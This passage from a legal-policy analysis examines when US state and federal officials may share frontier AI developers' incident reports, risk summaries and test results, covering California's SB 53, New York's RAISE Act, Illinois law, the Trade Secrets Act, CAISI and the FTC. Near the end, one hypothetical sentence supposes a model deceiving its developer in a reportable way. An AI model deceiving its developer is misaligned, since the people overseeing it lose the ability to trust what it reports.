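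New York's office decides whether to pass a filing on, but it must consider sending incident reports and summaries to the state Attorney General "as appropriate". A filing made for safety purposes may therefore reach the official who can seek penalties against the company that submitted it.

### Passing on an employee's report

California is the only state whose clause expressly covers employee reports. Law firm summaries such as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) leave out employee reports and describe the clause as a power to share incident reports.

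An employee's report can identify its author even after an official removes the name. Suppose a developer's employee tells the Attorney General that managers ignored the results of a particular test. If only five people saw those results, the company could quickly work out who made the report. The receiving agency could also reveal the employee's identity by asking the company about the test.

Under the law, officials are to consider the company's trade secrets and cybersecurity before they transmit such a report. The law does not list the risk of exposing the employee, but officials should consider that too. They could ask the employee for consent, or send a description of the danger instead of the report. They should also get the recipient to agree to check with them before contacting the company. An employee who wants a federal agency to know can also report to it directly.

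The legal remedies for retaliation are a poor substitute for this care. An employee can sue, but the state's fine for violating the whistleblower protections is at most $10,000 (Institute for Law & AI, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*), which is trivial for a large frontier developer.

An official also has to check who wrote the report. The transmission clause covers reports from "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this could include a large share of a developer's staff or only part of its safety team. Other employees have legal protection when they report violations of SB 53, but the transmission clause does not clearly cover their reports. The definition also excludes contractors. In November, the experts advising Newsom recommended that the state extend whistleblower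 protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. If legislators wanted the state to be able to pass on those groups' reports, a bill extending the protection would also need to amend the transmission clause.

An employee complaint made to the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline may also reach another agency, even if nobody uses the transmission clause. The law directs the Attorney General to refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. An employee who wants to control where the information goes may want to ask about referrals before giving details.

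Illinois protects employees who report to the agency, the Attorney General or a federal authority, but its transmission clause does not mention their reports. Its public-records exemption also appears to cite the wrong section for these reports, which is another reason for caution. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. If an employee in either state used the public channel to report an incident, the document would probably count as an incident report, which the state could transmit.

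### Practice so far

The Cal OES reporting page describes submissions as confidential, but it does not state when the office would pass a report on, who would approve that, or whether the office has ever done so. The yearly summaries may not include this information either, because the law requires them to cover incidents but not whether reports were passed on. New York and Illinois will have no filings to pass on until their laws take effect in January.

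Governor Newsom's recommendations of 18 November include wider incident reporting in California, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. His announcement, as printed in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), proposes no change to the transmission clause. If the legislature expands reporting and leaves the clause unchanged, California will be able to send the federal government reports of more kinds of incident, but its power to share internal-use summaries will be no clearer.

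### A federal request for one summary

Suppose that in March 2027 CAISI asks all three states for the same developer's latest internal-use risk summary. Each official should work through the questions in this order:

1. **Does the clause cover the record?** In New York it does. In California and Illinois it does not, and the official should not send the summary unless the agency's lawyers can identify another legal power to do so.
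2. **Does it cover the recipient?** CAISI is a governmental entity, so New York can continue. California and Illinois could send CAISI an incident report, if they have one that answers its question.
3. **What should the official weigh?** New York's office should ask why CAISI needs the summary and what harm a leak would do, even though the second question is optional. It must also take reasonable precautions to limit access to people authorized to know the information, so it should find out who at CAISI would read the summary.
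4. **Who decides?** New York's office can send the summary or refuse, and it does not have to tell the developer. In California and Illinois, whichever office received the request should tell CAISI to ask the developer directly. Illinois can also give CAISI the name of the developer's designated contact, which the state does not publish.

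## When a federal agency may pass company information to a state

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorizes them to. California officials can rely on their transmission clause when they send an incident report to Washington, but federal officials usually have no such clause for sending company information to California. Neither a good reason for the state's request nor a promise to keep the information secret makes the disclosure lawful.

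Congress lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share confidential material with state law enforcement agencies. CAISI, which holds the test results that states would most like to see, appears to have no equivalent power.

### What the Trade Secrets Act forbids

The Act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021), covers all federal officers and employees and a few outsiders, such as private-sector employees assigned to a federal agency under an exchange program. Counsel Stack's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a copy current through Public Law 119-99, opens with the same list of people. The Act does not cover state employees, so once a state has the information, protection has to come from state law or a written agreement.

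The Act protects information about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, "style of work" and finances. It applies whether an official received the information in a company filing, found it in an investigation, or learned it some other way at work. For example, if a developer's employee told the Justice Department how the company guards its model weights, the Act would cover that information even though the company never submitted it.

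The Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived manual for prosecutors, lists the disclosure of confidential information among the things the government must prove, even though "operations," read literally, could include almost any fact about a business. An official should therefore not risk prosecution by sending a state a transparency report from the developer's own website.

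A federal official can break the law by describing a test result to a state official over the phone, because the Act covers making information known "in any manner or to any extent". Removing the company's name might not help, because so few companies train frontier models that the state official could probably guess which one it was.

The Act's wording is broad enough to include government recipients, and it makes no exception for them. One could still argue that a confidential transfer from one government to another is not a disclosure. The leading Supreme Court case does not settle the point, because it concerned release to the public. An official who risks a criminal penalty should assume that the Act applies.

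That penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the official also loses their job. Prosecutions are rare. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, from TRAC, a research organization that tracks federal enforcement, counts two in fiscal year 2026. An agency that discloses too much is more likely to face a lawsuit from the company.

### How Chrysler v. Brown limits agency rules

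The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979, available on Justia) that an agency cannot authorize itself to disclose company secrets just by writing a regulation.

The car maker Chrysler had federal contracts, so it had to report on its workforce and equal employment programs. In 1975, third parties asked the Defense Logistics Agency for records about a Chrysler plant in Newark, Delaware. The agency decided to release them, relying partly on Labor Department regulations that allowed disclosure in the public interest. Chrysler sued on the day the agency planned to release the records.

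The government argued that the Trade Secrets Act dealt with leaks by individual employees and did not bind the heads of agencies. On that reading, any disclosure that an agency head approved would be lawful, whatever powers Congress had given the agency. The Court rejected this argument, so an instruction from a superior does not by itself give a CAISI employee legal authority to disclose information the Act protects.

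A regulation can supply that authority if it meets three conditions. It must be a substantive rule, meaning one that affects people's rights or obligations. Congress must have given the agency power to make the rule, and the agency must have followed the procedure Congress required, which normally means publishing a proposal and inviting comments. The Labor Department's regulations affected rights, but the Court found that Congress had not given the department power to make them, and the department had not gone through notice and comment.

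The Court rejected every source of authority the government offered for the disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act does not authorize the release of records that fall within its exemptions. The "housekeeping statute" (5 U.S.C. 301) lets department heads manage their own records, but it does not let them disclose a company's secrets. The Labor Department also relied on an executive order against discrimination by federal contractors, but the Court could not connect the disclosure rules to any law in which Congress had dealt with releasing business secrets.

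Congress can authorize a disclosure regulation without explicitly mentioning disclosure, as long as a court can reasonably conclude that the power Congress granted contemplates the regulation. But the Court refused to assume that a power to collect information includes a power to release it, and CAISI's lawyers would have trouble overcoming that.

Chrysler could not sue under the Trade Secrets Act, which is a criminal statute, but it could ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. A court can set aside a disclosure that violates the Trade Secrets Act. Chrysler could challenge the disclosure before it happened because the agency had warned it. A company that learns about a transfer only after state officials have read the information can't undo the disclosure, so a federal agency should normally notify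 the company before it sends anything.

### Whether CAISI has the authority

CAISI has no statute of its own that could authorize it to pass company information to states. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that CAISI lacked permanent legal standing and that bills to establish it in law had not passed. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute since. NIST's announcement of CAISI's May agreements cites no other law or regulation that would let it give developers' secrets to states.

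The best argument that CAISI may pass company information to a state would rely on NIST's general duties, which include coordinating work on technical standards with state and local governments. *Chrysler* does not require a specific grant of authority, so the argument has some chance. But a duty to coordinate standards does not obviously cover sending a state confidential test results on an unreleased product. CAISI would take a serious risk by relying on that duty alone.

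Getting the company's consent is more practical. The Trade Secrets Act does not mention consent, but a company that has agreed in writing to let a state see a test result would struggle to argue that the result was confidential from that state. Whether CAISI has to ask each time depends on its agreement with the company.

Whether an agency may pass company information to a state also depends on the legal form of its agreement with the company. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* shows that CAISI sometimes uses cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which are contracts between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds software for secure computation. It is unclear from NIST's May announcement whether the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are also CRADAs.

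If CAISI's agreement with a developer is a cooperative research and development agreement, 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7) treats what the developer supplied differently from what CAISI found. The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information obtained from the developer under the agreement. This ban has no exception for disclosures that another law authorizes, so it is stricter than the Trade Secrets Act. It would cover, for example, a developer's description of how its safeguards work.

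If the research itself produces information that would have counted as confidential had the company supplied it, the law lets the laboratory's director protect that information for up to five years. CAISI's finding that a model could break into a certain kind of network might qualify. The director could decide not to protect the finding under this provision, but the Trade Secrets Act would still apply to any company secrets in it. A finding is likely to reveal something about the safeguards or the model's design, so CAISI would have to separate those details from the finding before sending anything.

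### Who at CAISI could approve a disclosure

Even with the company's consent, a CAISI employee would need to know whom to ask for approval, which has become less clear. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported in August 2026 that Raman, who heads the Commerce Department office that oversees CAISI, had become acting director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science policy director and the National Cyber Director.

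A Commerce Department official with formal responsibility for CAISI should approve any disclosure, with written advice from the department's lawyers. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), it is an independent division of the department, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal reporting line does not give the White House power to authorize disclosure, and under *Chrysler* even a formal order from the president would need support in a statute.

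The White House may still be able to block such a transfer in practice. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The instruction concerned public reports and did not rule out a confidential transfer to a state, and CAISI continued to work with other agencies. But the White House would probably disapprove if a CAISI official arranged a transfer without telling it.

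CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so requests and agreements may use either name. In September, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. The order does not require changes to existing contracts or regulations, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, so the new name should not affect what developers have already agreed to.

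### What the June 2026 order adds

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives states no right to federal test results. Its voluntary framework applies to "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities cross a threshold that the government sets. Under the framework, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. This access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements".

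The order mentions state and local authorities only as users of cybersecurity tools, which may include the covered models. A state could therefore receive a model to help defend its networks without receiving the federal government's assessment of what the model can do. The order provides for sharing those assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention sharing them with states.

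Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that testing under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. The order's confidentiality terms could then apply to some results that CAISI also holds. An official would need to check which terms the developer accepted for that model.

State officials cannot make that check themselves. The White House finalized the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about it and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework might contain a provision on sharing with states, but outsiders can't assume that it does.

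### Classified results

Some test results are classified, which adds separate requirements. The June order calls for a classified process to assess models' cyber capabilities, and according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) administers the benchmarks. NIST says CAISI's agreements also allow classified testing, but that doesn't make every CAISI result classified, so an official should check how the agency has marked the document.

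Executive Order 13526 requires anyone who sees classified information to have a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Executive Order 13549 extends this system to state officials, normally only up to the Secret level. A state official with a clearance for election security work could not see classified information about how well an unreleased model can hack, because that work does not require it.

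A state official who meets all these requirements may still be unable to receive the result, because the Trade Secrets Act also applies if the result contains company secrets. The agency could prepare an unclassified version, but that version might still contain the company's secrets. A state that receives a classified result can use it to understand a danger but cannot file it in open court.

### The FTC's route to state enforcers

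The FTC may soon have many confidential documents about frontier AI. Reuters reported in September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. If a state wants evidence from that inquiry, the law gives the FTC a clear way to share it.

Under 15 U.S.C. 46(f), the FTC may disclose confidential commercial information to a state law enforcement agency if an officer of that agency first certifies that the agency will keep the information in confidence and use it "only for official law enforcement purposes". PolicyRisk's *Title 15, Commerce and Trade*, updated to Release 119-110, has the same wording. Because Congress wrote this permission into statute, it satisfies the Trade Secrets Act and the FTC does not need a regulation.

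A companion provision, 15 U.S.C. 57b-2 (*Confidentiality*), covers material from FTC investigations, which it defines to include documents, physical objects, written answers to questions and transcripts of testimony. The FTC official in charge of the material, called the custodian, may give it to a state law enforcement agency on the same kind of certification. This rule appears in Justia's copy of the 2000 edition of the code, but Congress has since added rules on foreign agencies, so a state should cite the current text in its request.

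A state attorney general clearly qualifies as law enforcement. California's Office of Emergency Services probably does not, because its job under SB 53 is to collect and review reports. The California Attorney General could not certify a law enforcement purpose and then give the documents to the office for general safety monitoring.

The state provisions do not limit which laws an attorney general may use the material to enforce, so an attorney general could use FTC documents to investigate a false statement under SB 53. A foreign agency, by contrast, must be investigating particular kinds of violation, such as fraud or deception, according to the current text reproduced by CustomsMobile. An attorney general would find it harder to use the documents at trial, because filing a document in open court is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep it confidential. The attorney general should raise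 this with the FTC before signing the certification, and may need to ask the court to seal the documents.

Under FTC rules (16 CFR 4.11(c)), state requests for company information go to a liaison officer or the General Counsel. The state must submit a certificate that describes its investigation and explains why the information is relevant. When the FTC grants the request, it sends the company a copy of the certificate, though possibly too late for the company to stop the transfer.

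The FTC may share company information with a state but does not have to, and it might not want to help enforce a state AI law. Its proposed policy statement of July 2026 treats some of these laws as preempted. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. Nothing suggests that the FTC has refused such a request, but a state attorney general would have a better chance of getting information for a consumer deception case, since the FTC brings such cases itself.

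### Working through a request

A federal official can use the same five questions for each kind of information. The answers differ a good deal.

| | CAISI test result | FTC investigative material | Classified result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did it come from? | The developer, or CAISI's own testing | The company, an employee or another witness | NSA testing, or CAISI testing in a classified setting |
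| Which law did it come under? | No law required the developer to submit it; the cooperative research statute may apply | The FTC's statutes | The classification orders, and any law that covers the company information in it |
| What authorizes disclosure to a state? | No statute or regulation that is apparent; the company's written consent is the practical route | 15 U.S.C. 46(f) or 57b-2 | Clearance and need to know, plus a separate basis for disclosing company secrets |
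| Who approves it? | A responsible Commerce Department official, with legal advice | The FTC's liaison officer or General Counsel | The agency that classified it, and the agency responsible for the company information |
| What must the state put in writing? | Who will read it, what they may use it for, and a promise not to pass it on | The statutory certification | A nondisclosure agreement from each reader, plus any terms the company set |

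### A state attorney general asks for a test result

Suppose that in May 2027 New York's attorney general reads a developer's internal-use risk summary, which describes the cyber risk from an unreleased model as low. The attorney general suspects that CAISI's tests found a higher risk and asks for the results to help decide whether the developer made a false statement.

CAISI should first separate the developer's documents, its own findings and any classified material in its file. If its agreement with the developer is a CRADA, CAISI cannot disclose the developer's confidential documents, and the law governing CRADAs might also give the findings some protection. The Trade Secrets Act would cover any company secrets in the findings, whatever form the agreement takes. To share classified material, CAISI would need approval from the agency that classified it.

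CAISI then needs a law that authorizes it to send the findings. Because the developer provided the model under an agreement, no reporting statute with a sharing clause applies. CAISI cannot use the FTC's statute, because Congress gave that sharing power only to the FTC. Without the developer's consent, CAISI should refuse the request. It should also avoid confirming that it tested the model, because the existence of an unreleased model may be confidential. CAISI can more safely cite NIST's published total of its evaluations, which does not link unreleased models to particular companies.

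In its refusal, CAISI should suggest that the attorney general ask the developer. A state subpoena generally cannot force a federal agency to hand over records, but New York can use its own investigative powers against the company. The developer may well know what CAISI found, since NIST describes the agreements as supporting information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, which would be difficult if CAISI did not share its findings with developers. The developer might object that its agreement with CAISI prevents it from disclosing the findings, and it could not hand over anything classified.

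If the developer agrees to let CAISI send the result, CAISI should get that consent in writing. The document should identify the result, who may read it and what they may use it for, and New York should agree to the same terms. A developer that suspects it is facing a penalty case will probably refuse, but it might let technical staff in New York's frontier AI office read the result for safety purposes if the office promised not to pass it to the attorney general.

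The attorney general may have more success with the FTC. If an FTC inquiry has obtained the developer's copy of CAISI's unclassified findings, the attorney general can sign the certification and request the findings. The FTC could then lawfully send New York much of what CAISI had to withhold.

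## The limits companies place on onward sharing

A developer that gives CAISI access to an unreleased model can first set conditions, including who else may see the test results. A developer that reports an incident to California has much less bargaining power, because state law requires the report and lets officials share it. When a company claims control over who receives its information, an official should first check whether the company volunteered the information or had to file it.

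Companies mainly use five kinds of limit, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

| Limit | Does it bind the receiving agency? | Effect of a mandatory reporting law | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Only if that agency signed it | The company must still file what the law requires | A contract claim, if the agreement is enforceable |
| Consent requirement | It binds the agency that agreed to ask; the recipient needs its own promise | A state can still use its transmission clause | A contract claim, or a court order if the company learns of the transfer in time |
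| Redaction before filing | The agency never receives the text | The company cannot remove required content | The company faces penalties if it removes too much |
| Supervised viewing | The agency gets no copy, but only an agreement stops officials from repeating what they saw | Viewing cannot replace a required filing | A contract claim, and the company can end access |
| Handling label | By custom only, unless an agreement adopts the label | None of the company's duties change | The company may stop sharing |

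### Confidentiality agreements and consent

A developer's confidentiality agreement with CAISI does not bind California. If CAISI sent the state a test result with the developer's permission, and a state employee emailed it to a journalist, the developer would have no contract claim against the state. To have one, it would need its own agreement with California, or a term requiring CAISI to get each recipient to sign a confidentiality promise that the developer could enforce.

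Suing is difficult even when the agency has signed an agreement. A company with an enforceable federal contract can generally seek money in the Court of Federal Claims, but money is a poor remedy for a lost secret, and that court normally cannot order an agency to keep information confidential. If the company learns of a transfer beforehand, it can ask another court to block it, as Chrysler did.

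A promise in an executive order is weaker still. The White House order of June 2026 calls for confidentiality terms but states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer that wants to rely on those terms needs them in a contract.

Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, developers also can't enforce a confidentiality agreement or other contract that prevents covered safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state or a federal authority.

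A consent requirement may mean that the agency must ask the company before every transfer. A looser version lets the agency notify the company and then share the information unless the company objects by a deadline. A company can also consent in advance to named recipients. Congress sometimes writes the requirement into a statute, as it did for protected critical infrastructure information (PCII), which a state generally may not pass on without the submitter's written consent.

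California's transmission clause does not require the developer's consent. Even if a developer writes "no onward sharing without consent" at the top of an incident report, the state can send the report to the federal government. The note would still help officials see what the company considers sensitive, which they have to take into account before sending the report.

### Redaction, supervised viewing and labels

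Redaction is the most reliable limit, because an agency cannot pass on text that it never received. But the legal right to redact does not cover every document a company submits. In Illinois, it applies when a developer "publishes documents" under the section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and audits. Incident reports come under a different section, which contains no right to redact. Internal-use risk summaries go to the state without being published, so the right does not clearly cover them.

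The company controls the incident report and the summary because it writes them. An incident report needs only a short statement, and a summary leaves out most of the underlying evidence by design. But if the omissions make a summary materially misleading about catastrophic risk, a large developer in Illinois faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

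Supervised viewing lets officials read a document at the company's office, or on a screen the company controls, without taking a copy. Software may eventually do some of the supervising. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working in March 2026 with OpenMined, the secure-computation nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Tools of this kind can in principle let an evaluator run an approved test on data that stays with its owner and receive only the answer.

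A state that has only viewed a document has no copy to forward, and if a dispute later arises over what the document contained, officials can rely only on their memories and any notes the company allowed. Supervised viewing suits a technical question, such as whether a developer tested for a particular kind of attack, but a state preparing a penalty case should insist on a copy.

The best-known handling labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol, which cybersecurity teams use to show how widely a message may be shared. An international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), maintains it. A red label limits the message to the people who received it. Amber lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need to know, and a stricter form excludes clients. Green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear sets no limit.

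A recipient who wants to share more widely is supposed to ask the source first, but the labels have no legal force of their own. Under FIRST's standard, the labels are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. If a developer marks an incident report red, California can still send it to CAISI. A company that wants a label to bind an agency needs the agency to accept the definitions in a written agreement.

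### What is public about CAISI's agreements

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to be public. Government announcements describe the agreements' purpose but not their confidentiality terms, and none mentions sharing with states. The agreements may forbid it, allow it with consent, or not address it. An official who needs to know can ask CAISI or the developer for the relevant clause.

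The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024, when CAISI was still the U.S. AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as memoranda of understanding. Governments often use such memoranda to record intentions without creating an enforceable contract, but calling an agreement a memorandum does not determine whether it is enforceable.

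Those memoranda would be a poor guide to the current terms even if they were public. When NIST announced the three newer agreements in May 2026, it said that the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it did not say which terms had changed.

NIST's May announcement says that the agreements "support information-sharing" and that evaluators "from across government" may take part. Both phrases could mislead a state official. The second introduces the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members come from federal agencies, so it shows that developers accept some sharing beyond CAISI but not that they have accepted sharing with states.

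It is also unclear how widely the agreements allow information to be shared within the federal government. According to PBS News, CAISI staff now informally report to a White House office. Whether that office is allowed to see a developer's test results could depend on how the agreement defines the recipient.

The White House's separate framework for testing models before release is no easier to check. On 30 October the government told the Protect Democracy Project, the nonprofit suing for documents, that it was withholding all 30 records it had found (60 pages). The records include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The nonprofit had also asked for the terms that companies accept when they join GOLD EAGLE, a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

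The government withheld the framework under the exemptions for classified information, material that another statute protects, and internal deliberations. It did not cite the exemption for confidential business information, so it does not seem to be keeping the framework secret on the companies' behalf. The claim that the framework is classified is odd, because El-Mallawany (2026), a lawyer for Protect Democracy, told the court in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* that the White House had reportedly acknowledged in August that it was not.

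### What Illinois auditors may see and keep

From 2028, auditors will see far more of a large developer's safety records than Illinois officials do. The developer must give its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, restrict copying and note-taking, and impose confidentiality requirements. The agency and the Attorney General receive a redacted version of the audit report.

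When a developer tightly restricts note-taking during an audit, the auditor will have few notes to provide if the state later requests them.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to put these security rules into auditors' contracts well before 2028. It suggests adapting the rules companies already have for outsiders who handle model weights or test models for weaknesses.

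The redacted report should still be of some use to the state. The auditor has to describe any material departures from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and explain what kind of information it reviewed. For each redaction, the developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, so an official can see roughly what is missing.

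The act has no procedure for challenging a redaction, but it allows only those "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Failing to transmit a "compliant document" can bring a civil penalty, and the Attorney General could argue that a report with unjustified redactions does not comply.

The act does not exempt auditors from the developer's confidentiality requirements when they talk to the state, even if they believe that the developer has hidden something important. Its whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for managing safety incidents, so an outside auditor would struggle to qualify. An auditor would be wise to negotiate an exception for reports to the Attorney General before signing.

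None of this gives Illinois much to share with Washington, since CAISI can read the published version for itself.

### The industry's case for voluntary sharing

The companies' best-developed argument for these limits comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body, and six companies have taken part in its information-sharing pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper distinguishes between legally required incident reporting and voluntary sharing of safety information. For example, a developer might choose to brief an agency on an unexpected capability or on early findings from its own testing.

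The Forum argues that voluntary sharing depends on trust and quickly loses value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage. It wants clearer legal protections for companies that share. It also warns against arrangements in which joining a discussion exposes a company to a reporting duty, because companies would then limit what they contribute.

The Forum's own agreement, which its members signed in March 2025, is an example of the protection it has in mind. Members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They may use what they receive only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. The list does not include suing or penalizing the company that provided the information. The Forum reports that sharing led to concrete safety improvements in the first year, but its paper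 gives no examples and does not explain what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

The Forum is still exploring information sharing with government, so the agreement is more a model for a use restriction than evidence that one works between governments. A state attorney general who accepted the same restriction would give up some use of the power to fine companies, a power that companies exchanging technical warnings don't have over each other.

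The Forum also recommends voluntary channels for near misses and other less serious events. These would help if companies used them freely, but the state laws already exclude most near misses, so a company would usually decide whether any government learned about one.

### How merger review came to depend on consent

For about four decades, American merger law has relied on company consent for federal-state sharing. Companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait before completing it. Under 15 U.S.C. 18a(h), the material they file is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and no one may make it public except as relevant to an administrative or judicial proceeding. The provision does not prevent disclosure to Congress.

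State attorneys general also enforce antitrust law, and in the 1980s some asked for these filings. They argued that sharing a filing confidentially with another law enforcement agency did not make it public. Two federal appeals courts disagreed in 1985, the Fifth Circuit in *Mattox v. FTC* and the Second Circuit in *Lieberman v. FTC*. The wording about Congress is a strong point against the states, because the statute would have had little need to preserve disclosure to Congress if giving a filing to another part of government did not count as making it public.

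The FTC's usual certification process is therefore not enough for pre-merger filings, and a state that wants a filing from the agency needs a waiver from the company.

A waiver is usually a short letter that identifies the merger and the states concerned. In it, the company gives up confidentiality only as far as federal staff need to share its material with those states and discuss it with them. Permission to discuss the material matters as much as permission to send it, because the federal staff's own analysis draws on the company's filings. The company keeps its protection against everyone else and normally states that it is not giving up legal privilege. The state usually promises to keep the material confidential as far as its law allows.

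Each company can waive only its own protection. If a competitor gave the FTC documents during the investigation, the merging companies cannot consent on its behalf. Similarly, if a CAISI report compared several developers' models, one developer's consent would not cover the others' information. CAISI would need to get the other developers' consent or separate the results.

Companies grant these waivers because refusing can cause them more trouble. A state can issue its own subpoenas, and the company must then produce the same documents twice and negotiate with two sets of officials on different timetables. The state can also sue on its own. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed California to seek the breakup of a supermarket merger that the FTC had already approved with conditions. A company that wants to close a deal therefore has good reason to address state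 officials' concerns early.

Washington and Colorado no longer rely on consent for the initial filing. Their laws, which took effect in July and August 2025, follow a model act from the Uniform Law Commission, a body that drafts legislation for states to adopt. A company must send the state attorney general a copy of its federal filing if its principal place of business is in the state or if its sales there of the goods or services involved reach 20% of the federal filing threshold. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of up to $10,000 a day.

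Both laws also require the attorney general to keep the filing confidential, but allow the office to share it with the federal antitrust agencies and with states that have an equivalent law. The filing does not include documents that federal investigators demand later, or the investigators' analysis, so states still need waivers for a serious investigation.

This solution would suit AI incident reports better than CAISI's test results. New York's interoperability clause already takes this approach to incident reports. A merging company has to file with the federal government whether or not Colorado gets a copy. But CAISI's testing is voluntary, so a developer facing a demand for copies of every result could submit fewer models or ask CAISI not to put its findings in writing.

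### Whether companies should have a veto

Security is the companies' best argument for a veto over onward sharing. A CAISI report may explain how a model with its safeguards removed broke into a network, which would help an attacker. Each additional agency adds staff, accounts and computers from which the report could leak. A state can reduce this risk by asking for the conclusions without the method, or by viewing the report under supervision, but cannot eliminate it.

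There is less direct evidence for the argument about candor. The argument comes mainly from companies with an interest in the outcome, and neither CAISI nor the Forum has published evidence of how developers behave when a state might see their results. It is still plausible, because CAISI needs developers to keep cooperating.

Confidentiality terms may matter less to that cooperation than companies suggest. According to El-Mallawany, a Commerce Department directive on 12 June led to the worldwide suspension of public access to Anthropic's most advanced models within 90 minutes. The department used its export-control powers and withdrew the controls on 30 June. CAISI is part of the same department, so a developer has reasons to stay on good terms with CAISI even if their agreement is imperfect.

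The objection to a veto is that it lets a regulated company choose its regulator. A developer can give its most revealing information to CAISI, which has no power to fine it, while California and New York, which do have that power, get only a few paragraphs. If either state then asks for the test results, the company can refuse to let them be shared. Merging companies can also refuse, but they have a reason to consent because states can delay their deal. A developer usually has no such reason.

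Secrecy also makes the tests harder to judge. El-Mallawany cites an essay in which Jake Taylor, whom she describes as CAISI's founding director, argues for public, standardized testing tools. By her account, Taylor considered trusted and independent testing standards more important than the claimed risk of disclosure. If the methods were public, a state could ask a developer for the result of a known test without needing CAISI's report.

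On balance, a veto is reasonable for results that exist only because the developer volunteered a model, at least while no law requires testing. It is much harder to defend for facts that the company has to report anyway. The duty to report comes from the incident, and telling a federal agency in confidence does not remove that duty. If a developer establishes on Monday morning that its model has deceived it in a reportable way, and tells CAISI that afternoon, the developer must still report to New York by Thursday morning.

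### Terms to look for in an agreement or waiver

An official or company lawyer reading one of these documents should look for answers to the following questions:

- Which information does it cover? "Test results" might mean a score, the full report or the raw records of what the model did. The agreement should also cover what officials say in conversation.
- Who is the recipient? "The federal government" is much broader than CAISI, and "New York" could include both the frontier AI office and the Attorney General. Naming the people or units avoids the argument.
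- Does it cover a successor agency? CAISI has had three names since 2023. The legal vocabulary may change as well. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that White House staff were due to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence" by late November. An agreement that defines the covered models itself will not depend on what Congress does with that proposal.
- What does consent require? The document should state whether silence counts as consent, how long the company has to answer, and whether officials can act first in an emergency.
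- What may the recipient do with the information? A state that accepts a ban on enforcement use should check whether it can still act on the same facts if it learns them independently.
- What does the law override? The document should preserve required filings, employee reports, subpoenas and court orders, and provide for notice to the company where the law allows it.
- Whose information remains protected? One developer's waiver should not appear to release a competitor's documents, or the developer's own privileged legal advice.
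- What happens after a breach? Look for a duty to tell the company quickly, a right to seek a court order, and an obligation to retrieve or destroy copies where records laws permit.
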